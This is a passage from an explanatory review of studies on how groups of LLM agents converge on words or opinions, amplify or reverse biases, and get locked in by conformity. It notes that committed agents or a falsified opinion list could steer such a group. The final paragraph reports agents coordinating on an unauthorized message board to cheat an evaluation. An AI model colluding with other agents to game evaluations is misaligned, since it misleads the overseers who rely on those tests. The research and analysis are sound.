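The same researchers and the physicist Romualdo Pastor-Satorras studied larger groups in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Running thousands of live agents would have cost too much, so they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups. The simulations gave nearly the same results as live models.

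They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, and replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, many of them related to social groups. In 1,000 runs per combination with 24 agents, individual and group preferences diverged in three ways:

- **Amplification.** Llama and GPT-4o agents slightly preferred "Mexican" to "American", and their groups preferred it more strongly.
- **Bias from neutral agents.** Agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" more often.
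- **Reversal.** Agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when asked alone, but groups more often settled on "gay".

The direction also depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although the models' individual preferences were nearly identical. Testing one model is therefore of little use for predicting how groups of another will behave.

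The agents were choosing a word to match a partner's, so these results don't show a model's attitude toward the people the words describe, even when a group settles on a word like "African". The divergence, which the study calls "collective misalignment", would matter for alignment mainly if it also occurred in decisions that affect people.

Larger groups were more predictable. For each pair of words, groups became more likely to agree on one particular word as they grew, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose it. That size ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with two agents would have missed it.

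Majority voting shows why size has this effect. When each agent chooses an option 55% of the time, the majority chooses it 69% of the time in a group of 25, 94% in a group of 251 and 99.9% in a group of 1,001. Early luck can decide the outcome in a small group but averages out in a large one. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also reports that chance matters less in larger groups playing a naming game without rewards.

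For very large groups, the researchers replaced simulation with an equation that leaves out luck:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with history *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with history *i* has history *k* after meeting an agent with history *j*. The first term removes agents whose history has changed, and the second adds those who have just acquired history *k*. For most combinations of model and word pair, the equation gave one of two results. Either agreement on only one of the words was stable, or agreement on either word was stable and the group's starting point determined which one it reached. The few exceptions included large Llama groups that never fully agreed on "old" or "young".

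### How a starting majority can lock a group in

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the starting point. Its agents had no memory and received no rewards. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others' opinions and had to choose which of two opinions to support. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from open or closed borders to cats or dogs, mostly in groups of 50.

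For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed the same kind of curve:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here *m* is the share of agents who support the first opinion minus the share who support the second, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone supports the first. The parameter *β* is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own lean. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

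As an example, suppose that *β* is 2 and that the model leans towards opinion A. The table shows how likely an agent is to choose A, first with a weak lean (*h* = 0.1) and then with a stronger one (*h* = 0.3):

| Current support for A | Chance of choosing A, weak lean | Chance of choosing A, stronger lean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 20% | 12% | 23% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
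| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 80% | 94% | 97% |

Support for A tends to rise when agents' chance of choosing A is higher than its current support, and to fall when that chance is lower. With the weak lean, the tipping point is about 40% support. A group that starts evenly split moves to about 99% support for A. In a group that starts at 30%, agents choose A only 23% of the time, which lowers support and makes them even less likely to choose A. That group ends with about 4% support for A, even though its agents would choose A 60% of the time if the others were evenly split.

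With the stronger lean, the chance of choosing A is above its current support at every level below the final one, so the group moves to A from any starting point. Lock-in requires *β* to be above 1 and the lean to be smaller than

√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

which is about 0.27 when *β* is 2. In a real group, chance can still carry support across the tipping point, but this becomes rarer as the group grows.

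In experiments, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When self-identification started with 30% support, some runs ended with each option, and at 10% nearly all ended with biological sex classification. Groups of the same model always moved to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", even when it started with very low support.

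The condition for lock-in held for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula on 20 pairs per model by starting groups with 95% of members holding the opinion the model leaned against. Groups generally stayed with that majority when the formula predicted lock-in and otherwise returned to the opinion the model favored.

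Identical agents that all start from their own lean wouldn't normally begin with a majority against it, so something outside the group has to create one. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50 Gemma agents. The group changed its opinion and kept the new one after the 35 had left. On renewable energy, even 225 added agents had no lasting effect.

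In the example with the weak lean, 15 agents committed to B would be enough to turn a group of 50 away from A, and only six committed to A would turn it back. As in the naming game, it takes fewer committed agents to move a group towards the model's own lean. An attacker might not need any agents, because each agent reacts to the list it sees, and a false list could have the same effect.

De Marzo and colleagues overstate their result when they describe these groups as individually aligned agents in a misaligned state. "Misaligned" here means only that the group went against the opinion the model usually gives, and for many of the pairs, such as cats and dogs, neither opinion is more aligned. The agents also saw only labels for each other's opinions, with no arguments, and a model may treat a list of such labels as a hint about the expected answer.

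### Separating built-in bias from the pull of neighbours

Agents can agree because they influence each other or because they all have the same bias, just as employers' screening models can reject the same person without any contact. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, separates these causes by placing agents on a square grid. Each agent sees the "yes" or "no" of its four neighbours and answers which it would like to have. The log-odds of "yes" are then roughly

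ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = 2(*h* + *Jk*)

where *k* is the number of neighbours on "yes" minus the number on "no", *h* is the built-in bias and *J* is the pull of each neighbour. In half of the runs, De Nobili swapped the meanings of the two words, to distinguish a preference for a word from other effects.

The built-in bias (*h*) was much larger than the pull of a neighbour (*J*) in all three models, which had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neighbours had the most influence on Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, the setting that makes a model's choices least random, where *h* was about 2.8 and *J* about 0.35. With these values, the formula implies that an agent would still give its favoured answer 94% of the time when all four neighbours had the other one. For Phi-4-mini, *J* was close to zero.

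De Nobili estimates that the bias is about eight times as strong as the pull of a single neighbour. Four neighbours who agree have a combined pull about half as strong as the bias, which is still too weak to overcome it.

If agents agree only because they share a bias, a vote among ten copies of a model is hardly better evidence than one answer. Agents that copy each other don't provide independent evidence either, which undercuts De Nobili's suggestion that agreement would mean more if it came from influence between agents. In the conformity study, strong influence allowed groups to settle on whatever opinion they started with. Agreement is most informative when agents reach the same answer separately and for different reasons.

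The two studies seem to conflict, since conformity was strong in one and weak in the other. Differences between the models could explain part of this, because De Marzo and colleagues also found weaker conformity in smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Their agents saw 49 opinions, while agents in the other study saw four.

### How far the results carry over

#### Familiarity with the game

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that models may have learned the naming game from their training data. When they gave a model the prompt, it identified the task as a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid agreement. They also argued that agreement is trivial if agents keep the last letter that matched.

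In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli argue that agreement is easy within a pair but not across a group. Different pairs match on different letters at first, so the group would stay divided if agents stuck to their first success. When the researchers asked several models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, the models always answered "one player".

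A model's statements about a game are weak evidence for either side, because they may not describe what determines its choices. The stronger reply is that a model might learn from training data to repeat what works, but is unlikely to learn that M should beat Q. The bias also appeared when the options were random six-character strings. Familiarity may therefore help explain why groups agree, but it poorly explains which option they agree on.

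#### Prompts and reasoning

Each result holds for a particular combination of model, prompt and memory. In the naming game, bias persisted with two other prompt styles. In the conformity study, the curve kept its shape under five wordings, but changing the wording could move a pair of opinions into or out of the range where lock-in is possible. In the lattice study, a new prompt could greatly change the balance between bias and the influence of neighbours.

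The agents also had little chance to reason before answering. The naming game limited replies to six tokens, and De Marzo and colleagues turned off or minimized reasoning in the models that offered it. An agent that reasons first might notice that the majority has given no arguments, or it might find reasons to agree with the majority. We can't tell from these experiments which is more likely.

#### Identical copies

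All the groups described so far consisted of copies of one model, but real systems may combine several. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) ran naming games with mixed groups of models from seven families, and the groups adopted the stronger model's preferred name. An interaction test on identical copies may therefore not predict what happens when a more capable model joins the group.

In the naming games above, any two agents could meet. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) gives each of 16 agents only three neighbours, and describes some groups that agree and others that fragment. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the tables of choices recorded for the group-size study to test other networks.

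#### From games to working systems

The only goal in the naming game is to agree, so it makes sense for agents to copy each other. But in most real tasks, some answers are better than others, and an agent can check a claim or reject a bad argument. The games show that interaction can create or reverse a preference, but they don't show how often this happens in real tasks.

Working systems also contain parts other than models, and these can affect each other too. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the invented example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and the language model writes a crisis response. The employee's momentary stress leads to a formal report, although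 each part has done roughly what its developer intended.

A test of each part alone would probably miss this problem. A test of the whole system could find it but wouldn't show which part to fix, especially if different companies run the parts and can't see each other's. Neumann and Singh therefore call for audits that follow a request through the whole chain. Their position paper doesn't measure how common these cascades are.

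There is also evidence of coordination outside simple games. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated an incident from July 2026. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unauthorized message board to work together for days on ways to cheat the evaluation.
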